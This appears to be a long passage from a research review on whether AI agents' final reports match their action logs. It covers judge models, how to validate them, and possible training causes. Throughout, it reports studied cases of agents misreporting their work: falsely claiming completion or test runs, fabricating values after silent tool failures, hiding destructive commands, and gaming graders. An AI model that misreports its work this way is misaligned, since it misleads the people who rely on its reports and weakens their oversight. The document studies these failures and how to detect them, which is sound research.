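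Surveys of people show a similar difference between answering a specific question and volunteering information. In a Pew Research Center poll on a presidential campaign, 58% of people chose the economy when the question listed it among five issues, and 35% named it when they answered in their own words. *How experiences become data* reports that participants in trials of malaria and HIV drugs mentioned more when they went through a checklist than when they answered a general question. The extra information did not change which harmful effects the staff attributed to the drugs, but according to the study, some of the additional effects they reported might still prove to be drug reactions in a pooled analysis.

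In the committee study, Gosling and colleagues used a fixed questionnaire that required an answer about every act it listed. To report no interruptions, a student had to choose "not at all". If the observers had counted three interruptions, that answer was an under-report, and the researchers could measure its size.

An agent writing a free summary does not answer a question about each action. If its report does not mention deleting a file, the agent may not have deleted one, or it may have thought the deletion unimportant. A researcher who enters a zero for every unmentioned action is recording answers the agent never gave. Two agents may also write about different parts of the same work, so the difference between their omission rates partly reflects their choice of topic and style.

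Readers draw conclusions from what a writer chooses to include. *Judgement in a Social Context* (Schwarz, 1993) reviews experiments on people's assumption that speakers say what is relevant. In one, people read a description of a person from a group in which 30% were engineers. They put the chance that this person was an engineer at 76% when they believed a psychologist had written the description, but at 40% when they believed a computer had picked the sentences at random. Someone who makes the same assumption about an agent's report will take silence about failed checks to mean that no checks failed.

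A reader can't safely infer that a step passed just because the agent's report calls it complete and names no shortcoming. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents keep extending their own code, includes an analysis of 2,157 final reports. Agents gave this kind of report for 73% of the steps that passed, but also for 52% of those that failed. If half of all steps failed, such a report would lower the estimated chance of failure only from 50% to 42%.

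A fixed form would give silence a clearer meaning. A developer could require every report to state whether the tests ran, which requested files the agent did not read, and whether it deleted anything. Xu and colleagues tested something close to this on 30 tasks, 14 of which were also in the main study. They added summaries to the existing reports and measured how many of the missing facts readers could then recover, counting only facts that they could not have inferred from the reports:

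| Summary added to the reports | Median length in characters | Missing facts recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.7% |
| Open summary of progress | 1,573 | 3.1% |
| Summary in a fixed format | 3,184 | 28.1% |
| Summary focused on chosen kinds of fact, with the open summary's length limit | 1,461 | 11.0% |
| The same without that limit | 5,694 | 60.2% |

The researchers studied gaps in other tasks and chose four kinds of information: failures, facts about the code, progress and the state of the environment. An open request for a summary produced almost nothing new. Instructions about what to cover helped even when they didn't make the text longer, but most of the improvement came with longer text.

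Forms have weaknesses too. In the Pew poll, 43% of people who answered in their own words gave an answer that was not on the list, compared with 8% of those who heard the list. A standard form might not have revealed the password problem, so forms should end with an open question about anything else the user ought to know. Questions can also prompt false answers. Schwarz reports that 30% to 50% of people typically give an opinion on issues researchers have made up, partly because they assume a question must refer to something real. "Did you run any tests?" is therefore safer than "Which tests did you run?"

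The questions in CTXGAP are the same whether the reader has the reports or the full context, so comparing those two conditions is fair. But each set of questions comes from one agent's session, so another agent gets different questions. CTXGAP is therefore not a common questionnaire in the psychologists' sense, and Xu and colleagues do not treat differences between harnesses as a ranking of how well they report.

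### Omission of what the reader needs

A defensible measure of under-reporting starts with a list of what the reader needs to know. Let $s_i$ be 1 if the report conveys item $i$, 0.5 if it does so partly and 0 if it doesn't, and let $w_i$ be the importance of the item. Under-reporting is then

$$U = 1 - \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The list should include relevant work that the agent did not do, such as reading the six unread files in the voucher task, which the omission rate can't count. Researchers should draw it up before they see the report, or they may be tempted to include whatever the agent left out. They also need to compare reports of the same length, since an agent could otherwise improve its score by writing more.

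Xu and colleagues made a comparison of this kind, although their questions were not limited to what a supervisor needs. For 129 points in the sessions, a model with the full context rewrote the reports at about the same total length. The score rose from 67.2% to 75.5%. (The original reports score higher here than in the main study because the researchers averaged the scores differently and used a subset of the questions.) Better writing therefore recovered 8.3 of the 32.8 percentage points that the original reports missed, or about a quarter. A more skilful writer might recover more. However, the rewriting model knew how the work ended, while the agent had written its earlier reports without knowing this.

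Telling the model which kinds of fact to prioritise added only 0.2 points to this result, which could easily be chance. In the experiment with added summaries, the same advice had helped even at equal length. The results may differ because an open summary added to existing reports mostly repeats them, while a model that rewrites everything can use the space for something new.

A short list of essential items can take little effort to check. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, gave 14 combinations of model and harness the same six coding scenarios, three times each. One of his checks compares the final message with the command log and counts runs in which the agent claimed that tests passed without running any, used a destructive command without mentioning it, or edited files and then said almost nothing. Gemini CLI did at least one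 of these things in five of its 18 runs and Claude Code in two, while most of the others never did. With so few runs, the difference between five and two may be chance, and the total combines false claims with omissions. But a reader would want to know about every item on this list, and would not want to know about most of the actions in the SWE-chat logs.

Researchers also need to keep omissions separate from false claims, because an agent can reduce one while increasing the other. An empty report contains no false claims even though it leaves out every action, and an agent could avoid omitting any actions by copying the whole log. Yang and colleagues warn that rewarding agents only for avoiding false claims would encourage them to leave things out. They propose testing a scoring method on three reports of the same work, one overstated, one accurate and one that hedges too much. In one of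 their cases, an agent reported adding a tooltip in seven places, but one of the seven, a chart button, still had none. Deleting the whole claim would remove the error, but the developer would no longer learn about the tooltips the agent did add. To report the work accurately, the agent would list those and say that the button still needs one.

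## Who can judge whether a report matches the log

Before anyone can calculate the gap between a report and a log, a judge, either a person or a model, has to decide which tool calls each sentence of the report refers to and whether those calls support it. In the voucher task, the judge has to compare "I reviewed every file" with six calls and conclude that the sentence is false. Judges make mistakes, so the figure a study publishes includes their errors even if the harness records every call correctly.

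Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a model extract the claims from each report, then used rules to match each claim that named a file or command to the first log entry containing that name. The rules settled 45.2% of the claims, and a model judged another 52.8%. Each step can go wrong. When the researchers checked the planned steps that the model had extracted from agents' messages, 33 of the 171 were not in the text. They did not run this check on the claims extracted from reports. The rules are also crude. If the voucher agent had claimed it edited refunds.py, such a rule could match the claim to call 4, which only opened the file.

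### A lenient judge

To test the model that judged the remaining claims, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich coded 99 of them by hand without seeing its verdicts. For each claim, they decided whether any action in the log supported it.

| | Model: supported | Model: unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: supported | 29 | 7 | 36 |
| Human: unsupported | 37 | 26 | 63 |
| Total | 66 | 33 | 99 |

The two sides agreed on 55 claims, so $p_o$ is 0.56. The model accepted 67% of the claims and the human coding 36%, which gives the agreement expected by chance:

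$$p_e = \frac{66}{99}\cdot\frac{36}{99} + \frac{33}{99}\cdot\frac{63}{99} = 0.455, \qquad \kappa = \frac{0.556-0.455}{1-0.455} = 0.185$$

The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.109 to 0.262. Leniency explains only part of this low score, because the model also accepted the wrong claims. A model that accepted 66 claims, including all 36 that the human coding accepted, would have reached a kappa of 0.44.

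Some of the disagreement may be about what "support" means. In an earlier round that also allowed "partial" support, 77% of judgements fell into that category. Forcing a choice between two answers gives a clearer table, but many of the claims were probably borderline. The study reports no second human coder, so it does not show how often two people would have agreed.

In this sample, the model would put the share of unsupported claims at 33%, about half the human figure of 64%. A judge like this also hides differences between agents. The model caught 41% of the claims that the human coding rejected (26 of 63) and wrongly rejected 19% of those it accepted (7 of 36). Suppose a judge with these error rates assesses three invented agents:

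| | Claims really unsupported | Claims the judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 10% | 22% |
| Agent B | 30% | 26% |
| Agent C | 60% | 33% |

Agent C makes six times as many unsupported claims as Agent A, but the judge's estimate of the rate of unsupported claims is only 1.5 times as high for C as for A. The judge is lenient overall, but it overstates the rate for the most accurate agent because it mistakenly rejects some of that agent's many true claims.

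### Judges that did better

Yang and colleagues got much better results with FaithDetector, which runs on GPT-6 Astra. It receives the whole report and the record of the session up to that point, picks out the checkable claims, compares each one with the record and returns a verdict with its evidence. Its instructions draw on the subtypes of false claim that they had found in disputed reports. As a baseline, they gave the same model the same material and asked only whether it found any unfaithful claims.

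FaithDetector and the baseline were both run on 419 reports, and 2,356 claims from 409 of them could be scored. FaithDetector's macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for spotting false claims and for spotting true ones, was 93.06%, against 80.42% for the baseline. The difference was 12.64 points (95% confidence interval 9.71 to 15.49). In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", but the saved code loaded more items only when the user pressed a button. Only FaithDetector caught the error.

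The published rates imply a full table of errors for each method, so kappa can be calculated for them too:

| Judge | Unsupported claims caught | Supported claims wrongly rejected | Kappa with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lenient model above | 26 of 63 (41%) | 7 of 36 (19%) | 0.19 |
| GPT-6 Astra, plain question | 289 of 484 (60%) | 78 of 1,872 (4%) | 0.61 |
| FaithDetector | 421 of 484 (87%) | 42 of 1,872 (2%) | 0.86 |

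Even with the plain question, GPT-6 Astra did far better than the lenient model, so the detailed instructions explain only part of the gap. Astra is much stronger than Claude Haiku 4.5, which Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used to extract claims. It could also search the whole session, while their judge received a list of candidate actions. Their 99 claims were also harder, because the rules had already failed to match all of them. Yang and colleagues included easy claims and left out any they could not confirm or refute from the records.

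The human labels may also have favoured FaithDetector. One author labelled the reports and another verified the labels, which is a weaker check than having two people label them independently. The same team wrote the list of subtypes that guided the detector, and they acknowledge that their annotations and the detector may share errors. Two independent coders did agree well (kappa = 0.757), but they were sorting claims that an agent had already admitted were wrong into eleven subtypes, so the figure does not measure whether people agree that a claim is wrong.

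Smyth and colleagues gave their judge, Claude Opus 4.8, a smaller job. A script had already worked out which files reached the agent, so the judge only had to classify the wording of the report, and it never saw the log. It judged each of the 774 incomplete runs eight times, and all eight verdicts agreed for 705 of them (91.1%). In 43 of the other 69, the verdicts were split between an overclaim and an undisclosed gap, which both count as misleading. The judge is therefore very consistent, but it could make the same mistake eight times, and Smyth and colleagues report no comparison with human verdicts.

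Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison for a similar task in *MCAIR*. They gave agents tasks that no agent could complete as requested, for instance because a required file did not exist. People then labelled each final report by whether it disclosed the problem. GPT-4o-mini, a small, old model, judged the same reports with a prompt explaining that the tasks were impossible. It matched the human label for 564 of 584 reports, which gives a kappa of 0.93.

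The same model did much worse when it had to establish the facts itself. When it was given the full record of each run but not told whether the task was possible, it detected misleading reports with an F1 of 0.71. Its F1 for judging the wording alone would be 0.97. The two sets of reports differ somewhat, since the first also included tasks that the agents had completed, but the gap is large.

Advani tested whether judge models could tell false successes from real ones in transcripts of customer-service agents. Performance was measured by AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5. None of the five judges exceeded 0.65 with any of five prompts, even when given the full task specification. They rated transcripts with confident closing phrases more favorably, whether or not the task had succeeded.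 Those phrases can't fully explain the low scores, because removing the closing message, or everything the agent had written, didn't raise any judge above 0.65. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

Advani also counts a best score of 0.54 on AppWorld as a failure of the judges, but a perfect judge would have scored 0.5 on that test. It contained only failed tasks, some of which the agent had reported as successes and some as failures. The judges had to decide whether the agent had completed the task, so a perfect judge would have answered "no" every time.

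### Other agents as peers

Employers who don't want to rely on one supervisor's rating can also ask an employee's colleagues. Similarly, another agent could read the log and the report and judge whether they match. How much an extra rating adds depends on how well the raters judge and whether they make the same mistakes.

Human raters agree only moderately. *An updated meta-analysis of the interrater reliability of supervisory performance ratings* (Zhou, Sackett and colleagues, 2024) pooled 132 samples and found a correlation of 0.65 between supervisors rating the same person, with 0.57 for managerial jobs and 0.68 for others. *The moderating influence of job performance dimensions* (2002), a meta-analysis of ratings by supervisors and peers, found that raters at the same level of an organisation disagreed as much as raters at different levels. This conflicts with the meta-analysis that Hoffman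 and colleagues cite, in which people in the same position agreed more closely. The 2002 analysis also found that low agreement between peers and supervisors had more to do with how hard a quality was to rate than with different ideas of what it meant. If the same is true of agents, asking an easier question will improve agreement more than using a judge in a different position, which is consistent with GPT-4o-mini's two results.

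Averaging several raters helps if their errors are independent. When one rating has reliability $r$, the average of $k$ ratings has reliability

$$\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

With $r$ at 0.65, averaging two supervisors' ratings raises reliability to 0.79, and averaging three raises it to 0.85. Averaging model judges' ratings may help less, especially if the models come from the same developer and so make similar mistakes.

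Judges may also favour agents from their own model family. *GAUGE* (2026), a study of agents that serve simulated users, compared Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as judges. On a seven-point scale, Claude's marks exceeded GPT's by 0.75 points more for Claude agents than for other agents. Both judges rated the same agents, so this comparison removes the effects of each judge's general leniency and of the agents' quality. The remaining difference resembles the relationship effect in Kenny's model. It does not show which judge is biased, since Claude may overrate Claude agents or GPT may underrate them. The two judges ranked the agents in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.92. Such a bias is therefore a bigger problem for statements that depend on the absolute level of the marks, such as "80% of incomplete reviews were misleading", than for rankings.

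Hiding the agent's name may not help much. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own answers to medical questions more favourably than outside judges ranked the same answers, and concealing which model had written them removed only about 8% of the bias. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) discusses how a judge may also prefer its own family's answers because they are better, which is why it matters to compare judges on the same answers.

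Other studies found less self-preference. All ten judges in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) gave higher marks to work labelled as their own than to work labelled as another's. But no general preference for their own work remained after the researchers controlled for confounding factors and excluded two judges that barely distinguished good work from bad. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong tendency for judges to favour models from their own family. The bias evidently varies with the task, and none of these studies measured it for reports checked against logs.

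A judge's favouritism toward its own model family could still affect the studies that did check reports. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich list this as a limitation, because they used a Claude model as the judge and most of their sessions came from Claude Code. They planned a comparison with an open-weight model but did not run it. In OverclaimBench, a Claude judge found misleading reports in 59% to 83% of the Claude models' incomplete reviews and 90% to 96% of the GPT models'. The judge's narrow task leaves less room for favouritism, but determining whether favouritism contributed to that difference would require human verdicts on reports from both families.

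An agent is worse at judging work that it has just done in the same conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write code and then rate its correctness. When the code appeared in a fresh conversation as text from the user, the ratings separated working code from broken code almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the model rated the code in the turn after writing it, and to 0.89 when it did so in the same turn. The ratings rose mostly for broken code. Telling a model that it had written the code did not produce the effect by itself, and more reasoning did not reliably reduce it. The models rated code and actions rather than reports, but the result is a good reason to check a report in a new conversation.

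A main agent that receives reports from its subagents can act as a second observer, but only if it looks at the evidence. In one of Smyth and colleagues' release checks, Claude Fable 5 divided 221 files among six subagents and reported that it had then "personally re-verified" every serious finding against the source code. The important passages got a second reading only if it did reopen those files rather than just relay the subagents' summaries, which Anthropic warns that Claude Opus 5 can do. Its claim to have re-verified the findings is also a claim about its own actions, so someone should check it against the log.

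### Signals from inside the model

All these judges read text. MCAIR, the system after which Xu, Song and colleagues named their paper, instead uses the numbers that the agent's own model computes while it works. It combines the model's internal state at the first step, a weighted average over the last two or three steps before the report, and the state at the report itself. A logistic regression trained on labelled runs turns these into a probability that the report falsely presents the task as complete. The researchers tested it on three small open models and compared it with DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o-mini as judges:

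| Agent's model | MCAIR: F1 | Best judge: F1 | MCAIR: AUROC | Best judge: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.791 | 0.766 | 0.923 | 0.844 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.801 | 0.734 | 0.909 | 0.825 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.786 | 0.702 | 0.934 | 0.838 |

MCAIR had an advantage because it was trained on labelled examples of similar tasks and the judges were not. The data may also make detection look easier than it is. Every misleading report came from an impossible task, while 63% of the faithful ones came from tasks the agent had completed. A detector could therefore score quite well by identifying failed tasks, without distinguishing honest reports of failure from false claims of success.

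MCAIR's accuracy also depends on the kind of task. For Qwen3-8B, the AUROC on web research was 0.498, no better than guessing, when the training data contained no web tasks. A few labelled web examples raised it to 0.842. On average, between 22% and 27% of MCAIR's alarms were false. Each alarm applies to the whole report, so a person still has to find the false claim. MCAIR also requires access to the model's internals, which most customers of closed models don't have.

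Its main advantage is that it can raise an alarm before the agent reports. Xu, Song and colleagues used these alarms to make agents review their evidence in tests where every task was impossible. Under a neutral prompt, the share of misleading reports from Gemma3-12B fell from 57.9% to 19.3%.

### Checking the judge

A minimal validation of the judge starts with two people who code a random sample of claims without seeing the judge's verdicts, each other's answers or the agent's name. They need a "cannot tell" option, and the sample should include any claims that rules settled automatically. If the two coders often disagree, the researchers should clarify what counts as support before they attribute errors to the judge.

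If a judge catches about 80% of unsupported claims, researchers need roughly 60 unsupported claims to estimate that share to within ten points. When a fifth of all claims are unsupported, as in Yang and colleagues' data, they have to code about 300 claims to find that many. The researchers should then publish all four counts, because a single figure for agreement does not show whether the judge is lenient or strict.

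With those counts, they can correct the judge's rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_1 + q_0 - 1}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the share of claims that the judge rejects, $q_1$ is the share of unsupported claims it rejects, and $q_0$ is the share of supported claims it accepts. For the invented Agent C, these are 0.325, 0.413 and 0.806, and the formula recovers the true rate of unsupported claims, 60%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval for the corrected rate.

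The correction magnifies errors more when the judge is poor. The denominator for Agent C's judge is only 0.22, so an error of one percentage point in $\hat p$ becomes an error of 4.6 points in the result. With FaithDetector's error rates, it would be 1.2 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) analyses this problem and warns against using the same error rates for different models. Suppose half of a GPT agent's claims and half of a Claude agent's claims are unsupported. A judge with no false alarms catches 90% of the GPT agent's unsupported claims and 70% of the Claude agent's, so it rejects 45% and 35% of their claims. Correcting both with the average catch rate of 80% gives 56% and 44%, which widens the false difference. Researchers who compare agents therefore need a coded sample for each one.

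Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich selected their 99 claims according to the model's verdicts, so their selection partly determined the share that the model accepted (67%), the catch rate and kappa. Rogan and Gladen's formula does not apply to such a sample. But the sample does show how often each type of verdict was wrong. The human coding rejected 79% of the claims the model had rejected and 56% of those it had accepted.

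These two shares can be used to correct the study's figure of 35.3% unsupported claims, but the result depends on whether that figure is a percentage of all claims or only of those the model judged, which the paper leaves unclear. If it is a percentage of all claims and the rules rejected none, the model rejected 35.3 of every 100 claims and accepted 17.5, and the corrected rate is about 38%. If it is a percentage of only the claims the model judged, the corrected rate is about 64%. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich call 35.3% a lower bound because the model tended to accept unsupported claims. The first estimate is only slightly higher than 35.3%, and with only 99 coded claims it could be off by about five points in either direction. Neither estimate allows for errors in the matches made by rules, which the researchers did not check by hand.

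## Whether agents misreport in the same pattern as people, and for the same reasons

Once a judge has identified the false statements, researchers can look for patterns in the errors. The students in the committee study overreported desirable acts more than other acts, and they reported some well-defined acts fairly accurately. People who work in groups tend to claim too large a share of the work, and people may describe their actions as closer to their plans than they were. Agents' errors might follow the same patterns for different reasons. The evidence on agents is uneven, and some of these patterns have not been tested in them.

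### Errors in the agent's favour

Agents' errors lean in a flattering direction, probably more strongly than people's. In *AgentSWE*, 61 runs that built or optimised an agent ended with a written report:

| What the report says | Reports | Contradicted by the records |
|---|---|---|
| The work is complete | 40 | 9 |
| The work is partly complete or failed | 21 | 0 |

All nine false reports were claims of completion, which would happen only about 1.6% of the time if false reports were distributed at random among the 61. Six concerned newly built agents, and in four of those the reporting agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form. In another, Qwen3.6 said its web-research agent was complete and validated, and that every citation led to a source. In the previous round's feedback, both trial cases had scored 5 out of 100, with no matching citations.

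The zero in the table doesn't show that agents never understate good work, because an admission of failure can be shown false only if the work succeeded, and little of it did. The 50 newly built agents scored an average of 11.2 out of 100 on their final tests, and 20 scored zero. Similarly, in OverclaimBench, reports are scored on what they disclose only when the review was incomplete, so an agent that touched every file but said it had only sampled them would not count as wrong.

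*AutoformBench* could have caught agents understating good work, but all ten errors its grader found were false claims of success. In *Multi-step SWE*, agents either named a shortcoming or did not call the step complete in 27% of their reports on steps that passed. Some of these reports may have understated the work, but code can pass its tests and still have a real shortcoming. Clear cases of understatement by agents are therefore hard to find, whereas the students under-reported a typical desirable act 24% of the time.

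This matches the human pattern only in part. None of the studies of agents has compared desirable acts with less desirable ones, as the committee study did, and a study that looks only for false claims of success can't make that comparison. Tang and colleagues' results offer a hint, because in 27.56% of the episodes in which an agent misreported its work, it had also broken an explicit instruction and told the developer that the condition was met. To test the pattern properly, researchers could have users rate how much they want an agent to do each of 30 acts, ask agents how often they did each one, and compare the answers with the log.

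### Well-defined acts

Evidence is mixed on whether people report well-defined acts more accurately. The committee study found an effect of observability, but the study with audio recorders did not. The evidence on agents also conflicts. Most claims in agents' reports are about actions, yet few of the disputed claims that Yang and colleagues examined misreported one. This suggests that agents describe their actions fairly accurately, but users may have missed many errors in those descriptions.

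OverclaimBench suggests the opposite. Opening a file is about as well defined as an act can be, yet agents made false claims about it in more than half of their incomplete reviews. However, those claims each covered hundreds of acts, and an agent that wrongly says it opened "all 240 files" might be right about any single file.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich marked whether each of their 20,641 claims named a file, a command or a test result, so they could compare error rates for specific and vague claims. In the committee study, the observers were less reliable about vague acts, which lowers agreement even when the student is right. Comparing claims with a log would avoid this problem because a log records every kind of tool call equally well. The comparison would need a better judge than the one Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used.

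### Credit for joint work

In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents play a game that 764 people had already played. Each player chose one of nine places to look for food. The farther places offered more food but a greater risk from a predator, and the pair went to the midpoint of the two choices. After each round, each player rated their own share of the credit or blame on a scale from 0 to 1. All 800 agents ran on Llama-3.3-70B, with instructions that gave them different attitudes to risk.

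People claimed more credit for successes than blame for failures, by an average of 0.081. Agents had the same bias, but it was less than half as large, at 0.031.

This pattern differs from the one in research on shared credit, where members' claims add up to more than 100% and couples claim too much blame as well as too much credit. If both players claim 60% of the credit and 60% of the blame, each total is 120%, but the difference between credit and blame is zero. If both claim 55% of the credit and 45% of the blame, the difference is 0.10, although the blame adds up to only 90%. The game also involved no reports on finished tasks, so it does not show whether agents claim too large a share of joint work. Researchers could test this by dividing a coding job among several agents and asking each what percentage of the edits it had made. They could then check the answers against the logs, which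 would serve the same purpose as the counters in the handgrip experiment.

### Reports that follow the plan

The evidence that accounts drift towards intentions is weaker for people than for agents. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich take the idea from Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who argued four decades ago that people largely reconstruct, after the fact, the appearance of having followed a plan. They note that her claim had resisted quantitative tests, so there is no human figure to compare with theirs. They found that agents' reports resemble the plan more when the work has departed further from it, but this follows partly from how they defined their measures.

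It is also hard to say what an agent's plan was. In 535 sessions where the agent left both a structured task list and plans in prose, the steps in the two matched with an average F1 of only 0.275. Agents typically write the task list early, in terms of the user's request, and the prose plans later, after reading the code, to describe the next few steps. A report could move closer to one and further from the other.

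Some reports look like drift simply because they describe work that the agent did but the user did not receive. In one *AgentSWE* run, GPT-5.5 spent several rounds improving an agent that operates a computer, and the benchmark kept the version from round 3, which had scored best. The final report described improvements that GPT-5.5 had made to a file in round 4, but in the delivered version that file was identical to the original.

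### When a tool fails without an error message

Psychologists distinguish a person's disposition, which carries over between situations, from the effect of the situation. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, show how much the situation can matter for agents. Each question asked for a value, such as the balance of a fictional bank account, that the agent could get only from a particular tool. The harness forced the agent to call the tool, which always returned something unusable. The agent could report the failure, state a value anyway, or decline to give one and offer a false reason, such as a nonexistent policy.

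On the 688 questions in the main analysis, Gemini 2.5 Flash did one of the last two things in 10.17% of cases under a neutral prompt and 14.10% under a prompt to base its answer on the value the tool returned. In a slightly different test, using the standard prompt of CrewAI, a framework for building agents, the rate was 24.67%. Nearly all of these responses stated a value. False reasons for withholding one never exceeded 1.74% of responses to the main questions.

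The kind of failure mattered more than the prompt. These are the rates under the prompt that produced 14.10% overall:

| What the tool returned | Status it gave | False value or false reason |
|---|---|---|
| A server error or a timeout | Error | 0.0% |
| A redacted value | OK | 45.3% |
| A corrupted value | OK | 23.3% |
| An outdated or unavailable value | OK | 18.6% |
| Data without the requested field | OK | 14.0% |
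| No data | OK | 8.1% |
| A response cut off before the value | OK | 3.5% |

When the tool signalled that it had failed, the agent always reported the failure honestly. When the tool gave no such signal, the agent had to work out that the value was missing. The study also counts repeating the unusable text as an error, as in "The current balance is #Zx!!", so some of the errors would deceive few users.

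Sethi and colleagues then added a short paragraph instructing the agent to begin with a line stating whether retrieval had succeeded or failed, and listing what counts as failure. The rate fell from 14.10% to 0.87%, or from 97 responses to six. Two other instructions told the agent to check the value but gave it no set way to report failure, and they lowered the rate only to 4.51% and 6.54%. An agent seems to need an accepted alternative to answering. With the standard prompts of three frameworks, the same addition cut the rate only by a factor of between two and five. Every tool call in the benchmark failed, so an agent that always declared failure would have got a perfect score. The result therefore does not show how the instruction affects answers when the tool works.

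The wording of the goal can have a similar effect. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that, in a test where GPT-5 could falsify a log, it acted deceptively 3.4% of the time when the goal was worded mildly and 21% of the time when the goal was presented as the only thing that mattered.

The rate of misreporting also depends on the model. Sethi and colleagues found that their prompts shifted three other models in the same direction as Gemini, but the smaller ones misreported more often. Models given the same tasks in OverclaimBench also differed widely in how often they misled users. A measured rate therefore applies to a particular model under particular conditions, and a developer who changes the prompt or the tools' error messages should measure it again.

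### Memory and self-enhancement

Many of the errors people make in reporting their phone use come from faulty memory, but agents can often read the record of what they did. There is also some evidence that they can retrieve the right answer when a user asks. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes long, difficult tasks on which Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often stopped early and claimed to have finished. When asked whether it had completed all the instructions, the model typically admitted at once that it had not.

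This is one researcher's experience rather than a count, and the question may lead the agent to assume that something is missing. Researchers could control for this by asking the same question after tasks that the log shows to be complete. If the agent "admitted" to gaps there too, its admissions would be weak evidence of what information it could retrieve. Khullar and colleagues did not test whether models' leniency towards their own work changes on long tasks, when a summary has replaced the early part of the log.

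Self-enhancement in people is the wish to look good to themselves or to others. Khullar and colleagues' experiment offers some evidence that models don't have the first wish. Telling a model that it had written the code was not enough to make its ratings more lenient, while a person protecting their self-image would probably rate the work more leniently if told it was theirs. The leading explanation for agents is closer to the wish to look good to others, though the "others" are the graders used in training.

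### Training that rewards apparent success

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader may be a program, a person or another model. If the grader relies on the final message, the model can score as well by falsely claiming to have finished the task as by doing the work.

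Suppose the grader gives 1 point for apparent completion, nothing for a false claim that it catches, and $a$ points for an honest report of partial work. If it catches false claims with probability $p$, a false claim earns $1-p$ on average. Training then favours the false claim over honesty whenever

$$1 - p > a$$

With $p = 0.3$ and $a = 0.5$, the false claim earns 0.7 and the honest report 0.5. Finishing the work earns $1-c$, where $c$ is the reward lost by doing so, such as a penalty for taking too long. On a short task, $c$ is close to zero, so finishing earns the most. On a tedious one, $c$ may exceed $p$, and the false claim then earns the most. Smyth and colleagues make this argument in words. They add that developers often give one score for a whole attempt, so a false statement in an otherwise successful attempt is rewarded along with the rest. Redwood Research also attributes misreporting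 to poor incentives on tasks that are hard to check.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gave an early account of this kind. Its o3 model sometimes made false claims about actions it had taken or said it had finished tasks when it hadn't. OpenAI explained that models can learn to trick fallible graders because attempts that succeed in doing so earn a high reward. When it trained GPT-5, it therefore included tasks that were partly or wholly impossible, for instance because a tool was broken or an image was missing, and rewarded the model for admitting that it could not complete them. In the formula, this raises $a$. Deceptive responses became much less common:

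| Test | o3 | GPT-5 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% |

In a sample of conversations chosen to represent real use, a monitor that read the models' reasoning flagged 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's.

A year later, Smyth and colleagues tested three GPT-5.6 models and found that they misled the user in 205 of 219 incomplete reviews (93.6%). The models falsely claimed a complete review in 48.4% of the incomplete reviews and didn't disclose the gap in the other misleading cases. Since o3 never took this test, the result doesn't show that the earlier training had no effect. But any effect did not carry over well to these reviews, which were long but possible to complete. Training a model to admit that it can't do a task might not teach it to disclose that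 it left a long one unfinished.

Sethi and colleagues' results would fit a similar explanation. Some of the broken tools in OpenAI's training returned error codes, and a model trained that way could learn to report failures that return an error code without learning to notice others. However, Gemini 2.5 Flash is a Google model and may have been trained differently.

### Two accounts of how training goes wrong

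The account so far is what AI researchers call specification gaming, in which a model satisfies the measure its trainers reward without achieving what they wanted. Smyth and colleagues also consider goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns a goal that fits its training but differs from the intended one. Suppose the training tasks were so short that the model always did the work it reported. The grader would then have had no false claims to reward. But the model would have earned the same reward whether it had learned to do the work and then report it, or only to end with a report of completion, and it might have learned the second. The difference would appear only later, when a user assigned a longer task, such as a review of 240 files.

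Some evidence suggests that models take graders into account, which fits specification gaming better. Apollo Research found that GPT-5 reasoned about how its work would be graded in 48% of samples. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face while trying to game a test. The investigation found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. Neither finding shows that agents make ordinary false claims, such as having read every file, for the same reason.

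Smyth and colleagues did not test either account. An experiment could start with one model and train three copies of it, then give all of them long reviews that none had seen before:

| Copy | Training tasks | Grader | Specification gaming predicts | Goal misgeneralisation predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Short, always finished | Reads the report | Few false claims | Many false claims |
| B | Long, often unfinished | Reads the report | Many false claims | Many false claims |
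| C | Long, often unfinished | Checks the report against the log | Few false claims | Few false claims |

To separate the two accounts, the researchers would have to discard any of copy A's training attempts in which the report conflicted with the log, so that A was never rewarded for a false claim. If A still made many false claims on the long reviews, rewarded falsehoods could not be the reason. The researchers would also need to test the starting model, because it might already make false claims before this training. If both causes operated at once, A would make some false claims and B would make more.

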